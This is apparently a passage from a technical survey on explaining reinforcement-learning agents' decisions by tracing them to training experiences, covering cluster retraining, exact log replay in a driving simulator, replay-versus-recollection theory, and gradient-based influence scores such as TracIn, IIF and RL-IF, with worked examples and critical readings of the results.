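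Gottesman and colleagues applied the formulas to records of intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Out of 6,863 recorded steps, six changed the estimate by more than 5% when removed, one of them by 29%. That step showed a sudden drop in blood pressure that nobody had treated, and an intensive-care doctor judged it to be either a measurement error or a brief, harmless dip. After the researchers replaced the reading with the last normal one, the step no longer stood out.

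They also often found chains of records in which removing any one record had the same effect as removing them all. The robot's fall and its earlier step onto the landing form such a chain. They suggest showing only one record from each chain to save the doctor's time.

This concerns an estimate, not an agent's choice. The treatment policy came from a separate set of 346 patients, so removing a flagged step could not have changed any treatment the policy recommended.

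### Retraining without a cluster of trajectories

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, applied removal to the agent's actions. They worked with *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded runs, or trajectories, and gathers no data of its own. Ideally, they would find the smallest set of trajectories whose absence changes the action. But even 60 trajectories have about $10^{18}$ subsets, so the method removes whole clusters instead:

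1. A sequence model turns each trajectory of states, actions and rewards into a vector.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar vectors and chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. The method summarizes the full dataset in one vector, and does the same for the dataset without each cluster.
4. It trains a new agent without each cluster, keeping the algorithm, initial weights and settings the same.
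5. For a given state, it finds the retrained agents whose actions differ most from the original agent's. If several tie, it picks the one whose dataset summary changed least, and attributes the action to the cluster missing from that agent's data.

In a small grid-world with 10 clusters of trajectories, the retrained agents chose a different action in 2% to 14% of states, and all the attributions went to three clusters. Deshmukh and colleagues report that these influential clusters were about reaching goals and avoiding lava. Some of the trajectories presented to explain a decision never came near the cell where the agent made it, so a similarity ranking would probably have missed them.

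The results for Seaquest, the submarine game, are harder to interpret:

| Cluster removed | Estimated value at the start | States with a different action | Change in dataset summary | Share of attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | – | – | – |
| 0 | 50.9 | 92% | 0.48 | 11% |
| 1 | 57.6 | 90% | 0.95 | 5% |
| 2 | 66.7 | 92% | 1.00 | 4% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 94% | 0.90 | 3% |
| 4 | 58.2 | 90% | 0.55 | 10% |
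| 5 | 87.3 | 93% | 0.20 | 31% |
| 6 | 70.9 | 92% | 0.70 | 10% |
| 7 | 89.2 | 92% | 0.31 | 26% |

The retrained agent acts differently in at least nine out of ten states, whichever cluster is removed. A changed action is therefore weak evidence that a particular cluster supported the original action, since retraining without a random part of the data might change just as many actions. Many of the actions may also be nearly interchangeable, since the original agent's Q-values for the new actions are, on average, within two points of those for the actions it chose.

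Because so many actions changed, step 5 seems to depend largely on its tie-break. The attributions closely follow the change in the dataset summary, and the clusters whose removal changes it least get the largest shares. Clusters 5 and 7 together receive 57% of the attributions, although removing either one slightly raised the estimated value. (Deshmukh and colleagues write that the original agent matched or exceeded all the others, which these two rows contradict.) Removing cluster 3 reduced the estimated value to nearly zero, yet it receives only 3% of the attributions.

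The method also returns to similarity at the end, when it shows the user the three trajectories from the chosen cluster that best match the current situation. Retraining supports the choice of cluster, but nobody has tested whether removing only those three trajectories would change the action.

### What people and a repeat study made of it

In a study, ten people who knew the grid-world well chose the trajectory that best explained a given action. Their options included the method's attributions, a random trajectory and one from another cluster. They chose an attributed trajectory 70% of the time. When they could select every relevant trajectory, nine of the ten selected one of the attributed trajectories, but they selected another attributed trajectory only about as often as a random one.

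Deshmukh and colleagues conclude from the first task that people misidentify the causes of a decision 30% of the time. This assumes the attributions are right, but the method may have been wrong in some of those cases. Where people agreed with the method, they may have done so only because the trajectories looked plausible.

Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the results of *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* and found partial support for three of its claims: that training on fewer trajectories lowers the estimated value at the start, that trajectories in a cluster share a pattern, and that distant trajectories influence decisions. They added a numerical measure of distance for the third claim, which had rested mainly on examples. They also repeated the human study with 20 people and found agreement rates of about 72.5% and 63%, which they considered too low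 to support the claim that people can identify the attributed trajectories.

Another limitation they name is that the method attributes each action to a single cluster. If the agent can learn the same thing from either of two clusters, removing just one may leave the action unchanged, in which case the method credits neither.

Later work changed what the method removes. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) attribute actions to shorter segments instead of whole trajectories, because a long trajectory can contain several behaviours. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) use cluster removal to study agents that balance two goals, such as speed and saving energy. They record a trained agent's runs, train a smaller agent to imitate it, and then retrain the imitator several times, leaving out one type of behaviour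 each time. As with ProtoX, the trained agent never learned from those runs, so the removals show only which behaviours the imitator depends on.

### Replaying a driving agent's log

A table of Q-values makes it practical to remove much smaller pieces of experience. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained an agent with such a table to drive in CARLA, a driving simulator, and logged every update with its state, action, reward, next state and learning rate. Replaying the log from the same starting table reproduces the trained agent exactly, and replaying an edited log gives the exact result of the edit rather than an estimate.

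The focus is on *bad experiences*, the logged steps in which a safety or task event occurred. For instance, leaving the road carried a 100-point penalty and ended the run, while touching the edge of the lane carried a 1-point penalty. One edited replay skips all bad experiences. Another keeps them but removes their penalties, so the agent still learns what happened next and whether the run ended.

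The staircase example shows why the second edit is useful. Skipping the fall, as before, leaves the value of the short way at 10, well above the detour's 6. If the fall stays but its reward changes from −30 to 0, the value of going on from the landing drops only from 10 to 5, and the later update lowers the short way to 7.5. The robot still takes the short way, so it switched to the detour because of the penalty and would not have switched if the fall had only ended the run.

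The driving agent learned in six stages, each starting from the table of the stage before. The last was a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. Irfan and colleagues edited one stage's log at a time and tested each resulting agent from 40 starting positions:

| Stage | Bad experiences among updates | Goals, full log | Goals, bad experiences skipped | Goals, penalties removed |
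|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 19% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 25% | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 20% | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 32% | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 14% | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 22% | 33 | 0 | 0 |

For the full task, the log covers only the last 1,200 training episodes. Even so, the full agent reached the goal from 33 of the 40 positions, and both edited agents failed every time. In three other stages, neither edit made much difference.

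In the loop and pedestrian stages, removing only the penalties did more harm than skipping the experiences entirely. Without its penalty, a record of driving towards the edge of the road still rewards the agent for its progress, so it can teach the agent to do this again. A penalized experience can therefore support good driving, and deleting records because their rewards are negative could easily make an agent worse.

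Skipping all the experiences of an action leaves that action at its initial value, which does not make the agent neutral about it. In CliffWalking, a small grid task that Irfan and colleagues also tested, skipping the falls left the value of stepping off the cliff at its initial 0, compared with −109.17 in the full agent. The edited agent kept falling until time ran out.

The study also lacks a control for the 33-to-0 result. Skipping the bad experiences in the full task removes 75,614 of 344,627 updates, and Irfan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the damage may come from the number of edits. Removing the same number of ordinary updates would show how much. The replay without penalties is a little more convincing on this point because it keeps every update, but it still changes the rewards in more than a fifth of them.

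### The smallest group that changes a choice

The same replay can explain single decisions. Irfan and colleagues looked for starting positions from which the full agent reached the goal and an edited agent failed. Among the edited agent's last ten decisions, they found the latest state in which the full agent would have acted differently. They then asked why the full agent prefers its action, A, to the edited agent's action, B.

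A search removes small groups of bad experiences, replaying the whole log each time, to find the smallest group without which A is no longer the top choice. If the edited agent was the one trained without penalties, the search removes only the group's penalties. It considers only bad experiences in the explained state and in the states that A or B leads to, grouped by action and event or by training episode, so it would miss a smaller group elsewhere.

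After merging repeated cases, there were 47 decisions to explain. For each one, the search found a group of experiences whose removal changed the agent's choice, and in 46 the agent switched to B. A single experience was enough in 25 decisions, so the median group size was one.

In one example, the full agent steered left and braked, while the edited agent drove straight on with the throttle and left the road. The explanation is a single record from training episode 435, when the agent drove straight on in the same state and left the road. This record lowered the value of driving straight from 41.65 to 32.53. The table shows how the agent's preference depends on it:

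| Treatment of the record | Value of left and brake minus value of straight and throttle | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 6.14 | left and brake |
| Kept without its penalty | 0.48 | left and brake |
| Skipped | −1.49 | straight and throttle |

The penalty accounts for 5.66 of the 7.63 points between the first and last rows. The other 1.97 come from the rest of the record, including the end of the run, which cut off any later reward. Even without the penalty, the record would have narrowly kept the agent on the road.

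In 29 of the 46 groups, the experiences were earlier attempts at B in the same state. In another 15, they happened in the state that B leads to, like the robot's fall one step beyond the doorway. A search limited to the current state would have missed these 15 groups.

The success rate is high partly because the search tries groups until one changes the choice. The more informative results are that the groups were small and that the agent nearly always switched to B, one of eight other actions. But many choices were already close. In the full task, the median gap between the two best actions was 0.009 on a set of test drives, so a small edit could often reverse their ranking.

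To check specificity, Irfan and colleagues removed the same number of bad experiences at random from elsewhere in the log, and the choice never changed. This test was easy to pass, because an update to a table changes one entry and can affect others only through later updates. In a harder test, they removed ordinary experiences of B in the same state, and 6 of the 26 decisions that had such experiences changed. These decisions therefore depend on more than bad experiences, and a method that searches only bad experiences will explain them incompletely.

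The last test was whether the explained decisions mattered for driving. An edited agent drove up to the decision, and the full agent then took over. The full agent reached the goal in three of nine valid trials. In the other six, it took control one to four steps before the car left the road, which was too late to recover. With the explaining experiences removed, it failed in all nine trials, in the same way and after the same number of steps as the edited agent. The difference of three successes is small, but it is in the expected direction.

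Some of the 47 decisions are also odd choices to explain. The full agent had passed through the explained state in only 38 of the 140 cases behind them. In five of the 47, the agent had never updated the value of the action it preferred, and four were exact ties that the program broke by the order of its action list. The agent describes its situation with seven coarse features, so "the same state" may cover quite different positions on the road. Irfan and colleagues trained each stage only once.

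### Two different futures

The log in these tests stays the same after the removal. But an agent that had not learned from leaving the road would have driven differently from then on and recorded different data. Rege precisely defines the two tests this makes possible.

Each record has a *learning weight*, normally 1. If the weight is set to 0, the agent still has the experience but does not learn from it. In *fixed-log replay*, the altered agent then trains on the same later records as the original. In *recollection*, which Rege calls conditional intervention, history stays the same up to and including the chosen record, and the altered agent collects its own data from then on. Because those data depend partly on chance, recollection compares averages over the possible futures.

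The two methods can give very different answers. In fixed-log replay, the robot's fall determines what it chooses at the doorway. In recollection, the fall may hardly matter, because the robot could fall again and learn the same thing. If one trip in five across the landing ended in a fall, a robot that had learned nothing from the first fall would have about a 1% chance of making 20 more trips without another.

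Rege works with the effect of a small change in the learning weight. Let $F$ be the result of interest, such as the probability of an action at the end of training, and let $c$ stand for one possible sequence of later data. Then

$$I_{\text{recollection}}=\mathbb{E}\left[I_{\text{replay}}\right]+\sum_c \dot Q(c)\,F(c)$$

The first term is the average replay effect over the futures that the original agent might have met. In the second term, $F(c)$ is the result after sequence $c$, and $\dot Q(c)$ is the rate at which the probability of $c$ changes with the weight. Fixed-log replay leaves out the second term. This term is large when the record changes what the agent sees later and those different futures lead to different results.

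### A case where the two answers have opposite signs

Rege proves that the two effects can even point in opposite directions. The proof uses a two-armed bandit, a problem with two actions, or arms, each of which pays a reward with some fixed probability. The agent pulls arm 1 with probability $p$. After a pull that earns reward $R$, it updates

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}\;\leftarrow\;\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\eta\,w\,R\times\begin{cases}\;\;\,1/p & \text{if it pulled arm 1}\\ -1/(1-p) & \text{if it pulled arm 0}\end{cases}$$

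where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $w$ the learning weight. Dividing by the probability of the pull makes the agent learn more from an action it rarely takes.

The agent starts with $p = 0.25$, pulls arm 1 and receives a reward of 1. With a first learning rate of $(\ln 3)/4$, the update raises $p$ to exactly 0.5. The second learning rate is 2. To keep the numbers simple, suppose both arms always pay 1. (In Rege's proof, arm 0 pays slightly less often.) Does the first record support arm 1? Removing its update altogether, instead of changing the weight slightly, gives these results:

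| | With the first update | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of pulling arm 1 in round 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Final $p$ if the second pull is arm 1 | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| Final $p$ if the second pull is arm 0 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| Average final $p$ | 0.500 | 0.267 |

Fixed-log replay keeps the second pull unchanged, so the numbers to compare are those within one of the middle rows. Whichever arm the agent pulled second, removing the first update slightly raises the final probability of arm 1, so by this test the record made arm 1 less likely.

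In recollection, the altered agent makes its own second pull. It now chooses arm 1 only a quarter of the time, and that choice almost completely determines the final policy. The average in the last column is 0.25 × 0.999 + 0.75 × 0.023 = 0.267, which is far below 0.5, so the record strongly supports arm 1 by this test.

The replay result comes from dividing by the probability of the pull. Without the first update, arm 1 is the less likely choice, so the agent learns more from a second pull of arm 1 and less from a pull of arm 0. Both changes favour arm 1. The arithmetic is correct, but in the replay the agent happens to make the same second pull even though it is now half as likely to choose arm 1.

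In the main text, Rege illustrates the reversal with an agent that receives no reward from a poor arm and corrects itself. That example does not fit this bandit, because a reward of zero leaves the policy unchanged. The proof uses a rewarded pull, as above.

### Why more replays do not help

Rege shows that replaying logs is not enough, in general, to work out the recollection effect, even with a replay of every possible log and the exact probability of each under normal training.

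The proof compares two environments that produce identical data in normal training. After the first record, the agent's state is 0 if it learned normally and −1 if it did not learn from the record. The environment then produces a 1 or a 0, and the probability of a 1 is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma\theta}}$$

where $\theta$ is the agent's state and $\gamma$ is a property of the environment. The agent's final state is simply this last observation.

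In normal training $\theta$ is 0, so the probability of a 1 is one half for every $\gamma$. Replay also gives the same result for every $\gamma$, because removing the first record from a fixed log leaves the last observation unchanged and so has no effect. But when the altered agent interacts with the environment, the probability of a 1 becomes 0.12 if $\gamma = 2$ and 0.88 if $\gamma = -2$. The true effect is therefore −0.38 in the first environment and +0.38 in the second, and the two environments cannot be distinguished using data from normal training, however much is collected.

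In this artificial example, the environment responds directly to the agent's internal state. Most games and simulators respond only to the agent's actions, which makes the problem easier.

### When the two tests can be reconciled

If later data do not depend on the agent, as in offline learning, recollection gives the same result as the average of fixed-log replay. Deshmukh and colleagues trained their agents on a fixed dataset, so whatever the weaknesses of their attribution rule, they did not need to account for what the retrained agents would have recorded.

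Fixed-log data are also enough in principle if the agent affects its future only through its actions, and its update rule and action probabilities are known. Each possible future $c$ then gets a new weight, the ratio of its probability under the altered agent to its probability under the original:

$$\Lambda(c)=\prod_s\frac{\pi_{\text{altered}}(a_s\mid x_s)}{\pi_{\text{original}}(a_s\mid x_s)}$$

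where $a_s$ is the action in round $s$ and $x_s$ is the situation in which the agent took it. The probabilities of the situations and rewards cancel out. In the bandit, a second pull of arm 1 gets the weight 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and a pull of arm 0 gets 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. The reweighted average is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.023 = 0.267, exactly the recollection result.

The formula works only if the original agent had some chance of producing every future that the altered agent might produce. An agent that always takes its top action fails this condition if removing the experience changes that action. Even when the condition holds, the weights can become extreme. If the altered agent is twice as likely to take each of 20 recorded actions, that future gets a weight of about a million. The formula also averages over many possible futures, but a developer usually has the log of only one.

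Small learning rates also bring the two answers closer together. For the bandit, Rege proves that the gap shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided that $p$ stays away from 0 and 1. However, the guarantee weakens quickly as training gets longer. With $p$ between 0.1 and 0.9, a learning rate of 0.001, and the final $p$ as the result of interest, the bound on the gap is 0.00025 when two rounds remain. When 1,000 rounds remain, the bound is 62.5, even though the replay effect can be no larger than 0.0025. The actual gap may still be small in that case, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

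Rege also defines a compromise in which the altered agent influences which data are collected for a limited number of rounds, and the original agent's behaviour determines the data after that. With zero rounds this is average fixed-log replay, and with all the remaining rounds it is full re-collection. The error is the total contribution of the rounds left out.

The importance of the later data varies by task. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, accounting for these data made almost no difference to predictions of retraining in two simulated walking tasks. The tests on those tasks covered only two consecutive rounds of training, which left little time for the data to diverge. On FrozenLake, a small grid task, accounting for the later data raised the correlation from 0.461 to 0.687.

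For the driving agent, the explanation from episode 435 holds for the current log. The agent steers left and brakes when the log includes that record, but drives straight on if the record is removed. A developer can use this to see which records a choice currently depends on. But the agent would not necessarily have kept driving off the road there if it had not learned from episode 435. It might well have tried the same move a few episodes later and learned from that instead.

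Finding out would require training the altered agent in the simulator again, many times, because random exploration makes any two runs differ. Even replaying a fixed log requires one pass through the log for every removal. That takes little computation for a table of Q-values, but a large network would need a full training run for each removal, so researchers usually estimate the removal's effect from gradients instead.

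## Estimating an experience's influence from gradients

Researchers can estimate a record's influence from gradients without retraining the agent. A gradient lists how much a quantity, such as the log-probability of an action, would change if each of the network's parameters rose slightly on its own. Training uses gradients to update these parameters, and a record counts as support for an action if its gradient moved them in a direction that makes the action more likely. The estimate works best for small updates over a short stretch of training.

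### The cost of retraining

In *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculated how much computation retraining takes for agents with a replay buffer. Such an agent typically adds one record per training iteration, so it has about $I$ records after $I$ iterations. Retraining once for each record then takes about $I^2$ iterations. Since $I$ is usually between a thousand and a million, the total can reach a trillion iterations. For a simulated humanoid, they estimated more than 462 days of computing, even when retraining only once per group of 5,000 records.

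Retraining once per record would not be enough anyway. Liu and colleagues point out that leaving out a single record usually changes the final policy very little, while chance events in the environment make any two training runs differ a lot. Measuring the effect of one record therefore requires averaging over many runs.

Hiraoka and colleagues avoided retraining by using each group of records to train only a random half of the network's parameters. To estimate what the agent would be like without a group, they switch off that group's half and run the other half. This took about a day for the humanoid. The group still has some influence on the other half, because training on other records updates parameters from both halves together. The proof that the other half is free of the group's influence assumes this effect is negligible.

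In a hopping task, switching off the most harmful group of experiences raised the average return in the two worst of ten runs from about 1,000 to over 3,000. Some of the harmful experiences were stumbles and falls. However, the result came from the best of up to 125 half-networks, which might have done well for reasons unrelated to the group it left out. The agent also has to train with these masks from the start, so the method can't explain an agent already trained without them. Gradient methods don't change the training, but they need saved records and parameters.

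### Two gradients and their product

Let $J_i(\theta)$ be the part of the training objective that comes from record $i$, written so that training tries to increase it. One update on a batch of records changes the parameters from $\theta$ to

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\sum_i \nabla J_i(\theta)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Let $f(\theta)=\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ be the log-probability of the action to be explained. If the update is small, $f$ is nearly a straight line between the old and new parameters, so

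$$f(\theta')-f(\theta)\;\approx\;\eta\sum_i \nabla f(\theta)\cdot\nabla J_i(\theta)$$

The change splits into one term per record. The dot product is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, negative if they oppose each other and zero if they are at right angles. TracIn, a method that Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020 for ordinary supervised learning, adds up these terms over all the updates that used the record:

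$$I_i=\sum_{j\,:\,i\in \mathcal{B}_j}\eta_j\,\nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla J_i(\theta_j)$$

where $\mathcal{B}_j$ is the batch in update $j$.

A driving agent with two parameters, $\theta$, illustrates the calculation. The agent can slow down or keep its speed. Each state has two features, $x$, the first of which is always 1, while the second is 1 if a vehicle is close in front and 0 if the road is open. The probability of slowing down is $1/(1+e^{-\theta\cdot x})$. Both parameters start at 0, so this probability is initially 0.5 in every state. The action to explain is slowing down behind a vehicle, where $x=(1,1)$, and the gradient of its log-probability is $(0.5,0.5)$.

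The agent learns from four records in one update with a learning rate of 0.1. Each record's training gradient is its advantage times the gradient of the recorded action's log-probability. The record's score is the dot product of its training gradient with $(0.5,0.5)$, and its predicted effect is the score times the learning rate. Its actual effect is the explained action's log-probability after the full update minus that after an update without the record.

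| Record | State | Action | Advantage | Training gradient | Score | Predicted effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | vehicle ahead | slowed | 2 | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 0.100 | 0.085 |
| 2 | open road | kept speed | −6 | (3, 0) | 1.5 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| 3 | vehicle ahead | slowed | −1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | −0.050 | −0.039 |
| 4 | vehicle ahead | slowed | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

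Record 2 gives the most support for slowing down, although it comes from a different state and contains the opposite action. Records 3 and 4 match the current state and action, yet one made slowing down less likely and the other had no effect. A similarity ranking would tie records 1, 3 and 4 for first place.

Similarity is still part of the score. In this example, the score equals

$$\pm\,0.25\times\text{advantage}\times(x\cdot x_i)$$

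with a plus sign if the record's action was slowing down and a minus sign if it was keeping speed. The last factor measures how similar the two states are, and the rest belongs to the record. This is the product of a weight and a kernel that Tsai and colleagues derived, with a weight that depends on what the agent learned from the record.

The prediction gets worse with larger steps. At a learning rate of 1, the predicted effect of record 2 is 1.5, but the actual effect is 0.30. The order of the four records stays the same here, but it may not in a large network.

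### The sign of the score

Many papers describe training as minimizing a loss instead of maximizing an objective. The loss is the objective with its sign reversed. Record 1 therefore has the loss gradient $(-1,-1)$, whose dot product with $(0.5,0.5)$ is −1. Someone who read that number as an influence score would wrongly conclude that record 1 opposed slowing down, so the formula needs a minus sign in front when it uses loss gradients.

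Hu and colleagues write the PPO objective as something to maximize, and a positive score means that the record helped. Liu and colleagues restate the same score for a loss, with a minus sign. Some methods also measure the target as a loss, such as the error on a set of reference answers, and the two minus signs then cancel.

Definitions that measure the effect of removing a record reverse the sign again, so a record that supports the action gets a negative score. When Liu and colleagues study the return, they also negate the target, so a negative score marks a record whose removal should raise the return.

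### Scoring the records of one PPO round

Hu and colleagues applied TracIn to PPO. To limit policy change, PPO uses the ratio $\rho$ of an action's current probability to its probability under the policy that collected the data. With $\hat A$ as the estimated advantage, a record's contribution to the objective is

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

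where "clip" limits the ratio to the given range. At the start of a round $\rho=1$, and the gradient is the advantage times the gradient of the log-probability, as in the driving example. Hu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. Once an action with a positive advantage has become more than 20% more likely, the objective is flat and its gradient is zero. A record can thus stop adding to its score partway through a round.

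In their standard setup, a round has 2,048 records, and training goes through them ten times in batches of 64. That makes 320 updates, and each record takes part in ten of them. A record's influence score is the sum of its ten dot products, not multiplied by the learning rate.

The scores cover only one round because the next buffer depends on the updated policy. The agent samples its actions at random, so there is no direct gradient from an old record to the new data. Within a round, the buffer is fixed, so the problem resembles ordinary supervised learning. In Rege's classification, such scores stand in for a test with a short time window, not for full recollection. They explain how a round changed the agent's preference for an action, but not the preference it had at the start of the round.

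Hu and colleagues use two targets. The action target is $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ for a chosen state and action. The return target asks which records help the agent earn more reward:

$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\hat A(s,a)\big]$$

The target is an average over the same buffer, with advantages from the policy that collected it, so it needs no extra data. At the start of the round, the gradient of this target is the average of the records' PPO gradients. A record counts as harmful if its gradient points against that average, which is sensible as long as most of the gradients in the buffer point in the right direction.

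### What the harmful records had in common

The records with the most negative return scores tended to have wrong advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, they included moves away from the goal with a positive estimated advantage and moves towards the goal with a negative one. In MiniGrid, where the agent sees only part of a room, the estimated advantage was still positive when the agent drifted away from the goal.

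To check this in FrozenLake, Hu and colleagues estimated the true advantages by continuing the game many times from each state and action. Many of the harmful records had advantage estimates with the wrong sign, and the errors were large. An explanation that shows such a record to a user should include the advantage estimate, because the state and action alone would look like an ordinary move and the reward at that step may be zero.

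They also tried removing records by this criterion directly, without gradients. In FrozenLake, this worked about as well as using the influence scores, but in MiniGrid it did worse than standard training. MiniGrid has many more states, so the agent rarely visits the same one twice within a buffer, and the check on the advantages becomes noisy.

### Three phases of one driving action

Hu and colleagues also used the action target to find the three phases described earlier for slowing down behind another vehicle in the Highway simulator. The top records first shared only a pattern of actions and advantages, then also came from similar traffic, and finally had no clear structure.

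In the middle phase, a nearest-neighbour search would probably have found some of the influential records, provided it also checked the advantages.

The formula from the two-parameter example may explain the phases, though Hu and colleagues did not test this. Early in training, a network may represent most traffic situations in nearly the same way. The similarity factor is then almost constant, so the ranking depends mainly on the advantage. Once the network represents the situations differently, similarity also affects the ranking. If the agent eventually learns to slow down with probability 0.99, the target's gradient is a fiftieth of its size at 0.5, so every score shrinks and noise makes up a larger share of it.

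To measure the change, Hu and colleagues computed a *roughness* for each round from the records with positive scores:

$$R=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i<j}k_{ij}\,(u_i-u_j)^2,\qquad K=\sum_{i<j}k_{ij}$$

Here $k_{ij}$ is the similarity of records $i$ and $j$ in latent space, and $u_i$ is record $i$'s score divided by the largest score in the round. Roughness is low when similar records have similar scores. It was high in the first phase, fell sharply in the second and stayed low in the third. It followed the same pattern in Acrobot, a task in which a two-part arm must swing itself up.

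This measure has two weaknesses. Because the scores are divided by the largest one, a few extreme records can push all the others close to zero, which lowers the roughness even if the scores are unrelated to similarity. The latent space also comes from the network at the end of training. States that are far apart there may have been represented as nearly identical by the early network, so the first phase may involve a kind of similarity that the final network no longer represents. Measuring how close the top records are to the target state, using the network from the same round, would be more informative for an explanation.

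### Training without the harmful records

If the return scores are right, removing the records with negative scores should improve training. Hu and colleagues first tested this on single rounds. They went back to the policy at the start of the round, removed the negative records and trained again. The new policy usually achieved a higher return than the original one, while removing a similar number of records at random usually made the policy worse. One exception was a round in Highway where standard training had gone wrong, which makes the average gradient a poor guide.

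Iterative Influence-Based Filtering (IIF) builds the filter into training. To save time, it computes each score only once, at the start of the round. Across six tasks, IIF needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match standard training and 29% to 72% less time to reach standard training's best result. It also ended with a higher return in almost every task.

IIF does not always remove every record with a negative score. The table shows the average saving in rounds for different settings:

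| Share of negative records removed | FrozenLake | Acrobot | MiniGrid | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 23.5% | 29.2% | 67.5% | 28.2% |
| 25% | 30.5% | 35.1% | 60.3% | 22.7% |
| 50% | 33.7% | 36.7% | 67.0% | 10.2% |
| 100% | 32.7% | 35.0% | 75.4% | 8.9% |

In LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, removing all the negative records lost most of the benefit. Hu and colleagues suspect that the scores of separate records can't simply be summed, as with the robot's fall and its earlier step onto the landing. They chose the share to remove for each task after seeing these results and ran each setting three times, so the headline savings are probably somewhat optimistic.

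IIF was also used to train a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to write less toxic text. The filter removed about half of the model's answers and cut the time per round from 88 to 45 seconds, including 2 seconds to compute the scores. Training reached a better final reward than the standard method in about a quarter of the time.

These experiments support the return scores for groups of harmful records. An explanation of a single action instead uses the action target and shows the records at the top of the ranking. Hu and colleagues do not report testing whether removing these records makes the action less likely. They acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, and that TracIn assumes plain gradient steps while many agents train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step.

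### Following a record into later rounds

A record's effect can change after its own round is over. Liu and colleagues developed RL-IF to estimate the effect of leaving out one use of a record on the policy several rounds later. The method tracks $\delta$, the difference that leaving out the record makes to the parameters. For a loss $\ell$ and batches of $b$ records, the difference starts as

$$\delta=\frac{\eta}{b}\,\nabla\ell(\theta,z)$$

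because the training program no longer takes this record's share of the step. Each later update then changes it:

$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\Big(I-\frac{\eta}{b}H\Big)\delta\;+\;B\,\delta_0$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\delta_0$ is the difference at the start of the current round. At the end, the dot product of $\delta$ with the target's gradient gives the estimated effect of the removal.

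The first term is the *optimization effect*. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the batch's loss, which measure how the gradient changes as the parameters change. Later training shrinks the difference between the changed agent and the original in directions where the loss curves steeply upwards, but the difference persists in flat directions.

This can reverse the sign of a record's influence. Suppose leaving out a record changes two parameters by $(0.3,-0.2)$, and the gradient of the return target is $(1,1)$ throughout. The immediate effect of the removal is $0.3-0.2=0.1$, so the record looks harmful. If each later round of training halves the first difference and leaves the second unchanged, the effect is $0.15-0.2=-0.05$ after one round and about −0.16 after three. Removing the record now lowers the return, so the record was useful, because later training mostly corrected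 the harm it did through the first parameter and kept its benefit through the second.

Liu and colleagues found such cases in LunarLander by removing samples and measuring the effect. Two samples in which the agent steadied the spacecraft looked harmful over a short period but helped in the long run. Scores from a single round also tended to overrate samples from late in an episode. A list of the top-scoring samples may therefore include too many from the end of an episode and too few of the earlier steps that made them possible.

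The second term, $B\,\delta_0$, is the *sampling effect*. It accounts for the different data the agent collects when its changed policy chooses different actions. If the removal makes an action more likely, the matrix $B$ gives records of that action more weight in later updates. In practice, Liu and colleagues compute this effect from the action probabilities alone, which leaves out changes in how often the agent reaches each state. This omission is serious for the robot beside the stairs, because a robot that takes the detour no longer reaches the landing.

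RL-IF starts from the target's gradient at the end of training and works backwards through the updates, adjusting that one vector at each step. A record's score is the dot product of the adjusted vector with the record's training gradient. A single backward pass therefore scores all the records, without tracking a separate $\delta$ for each one. The method needs only the product of $H$ with a vector, so it doesn't have to compute the full matrix. But it needs the parameters and batches from every update in the period, which limits how far back it can go for a large network.

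Dropping the sampling effect reduces the computation the method needs. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting error, relative to the size of the optimization effect, is at most $e^{\alpha}n^{\alpha}-1$ over $n$ later rounds, where $\alpha$ grows with the learning rate, the size of the gradients and how sensitive the collected data are to the policy. Over five rounds, the bound is 0.30 for $\alpha=0.1$ and about 184 for $\alpha=2$, which is too large to be useful. The proof assumes that the learning rate falls from round to round.

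### How well the scores predict retraining

Since the effect of one record is hard to measure, Liu and colleagues mainly tested removing large groups of records. The *linear data modeling score* is the rank correlation, over many groups, between the sum of a group's influence scores and what happens when the agent trains without that group. A score of 1 means the method ranks the groups correctly, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

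The experiments used two simulated walking tasks, Ant and HalfCheetah, with 100 random groups of 4,096 samples. For each group, the agent was retrained 32 times without that group and allowed to collect new data after the removal.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF, optimization effect only | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.19 | 0.22 |

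RL-IF is clearly better than TracIn, whose result for Ant is indistinguishable from zero. But a rank correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the ranks. Noise in the retraining results, which would limit any method, may partly explain why the correlation isn't higher.

The test also covers only two consecutive rounds, while full training lasts 500 rounds for these tasks. Each removal took out as many samples as a whole round collects, which is 4,096 with the settings that Liu and colleagues list. A method could rank groups this large fairly well and still pick the wrong three records to show a user.

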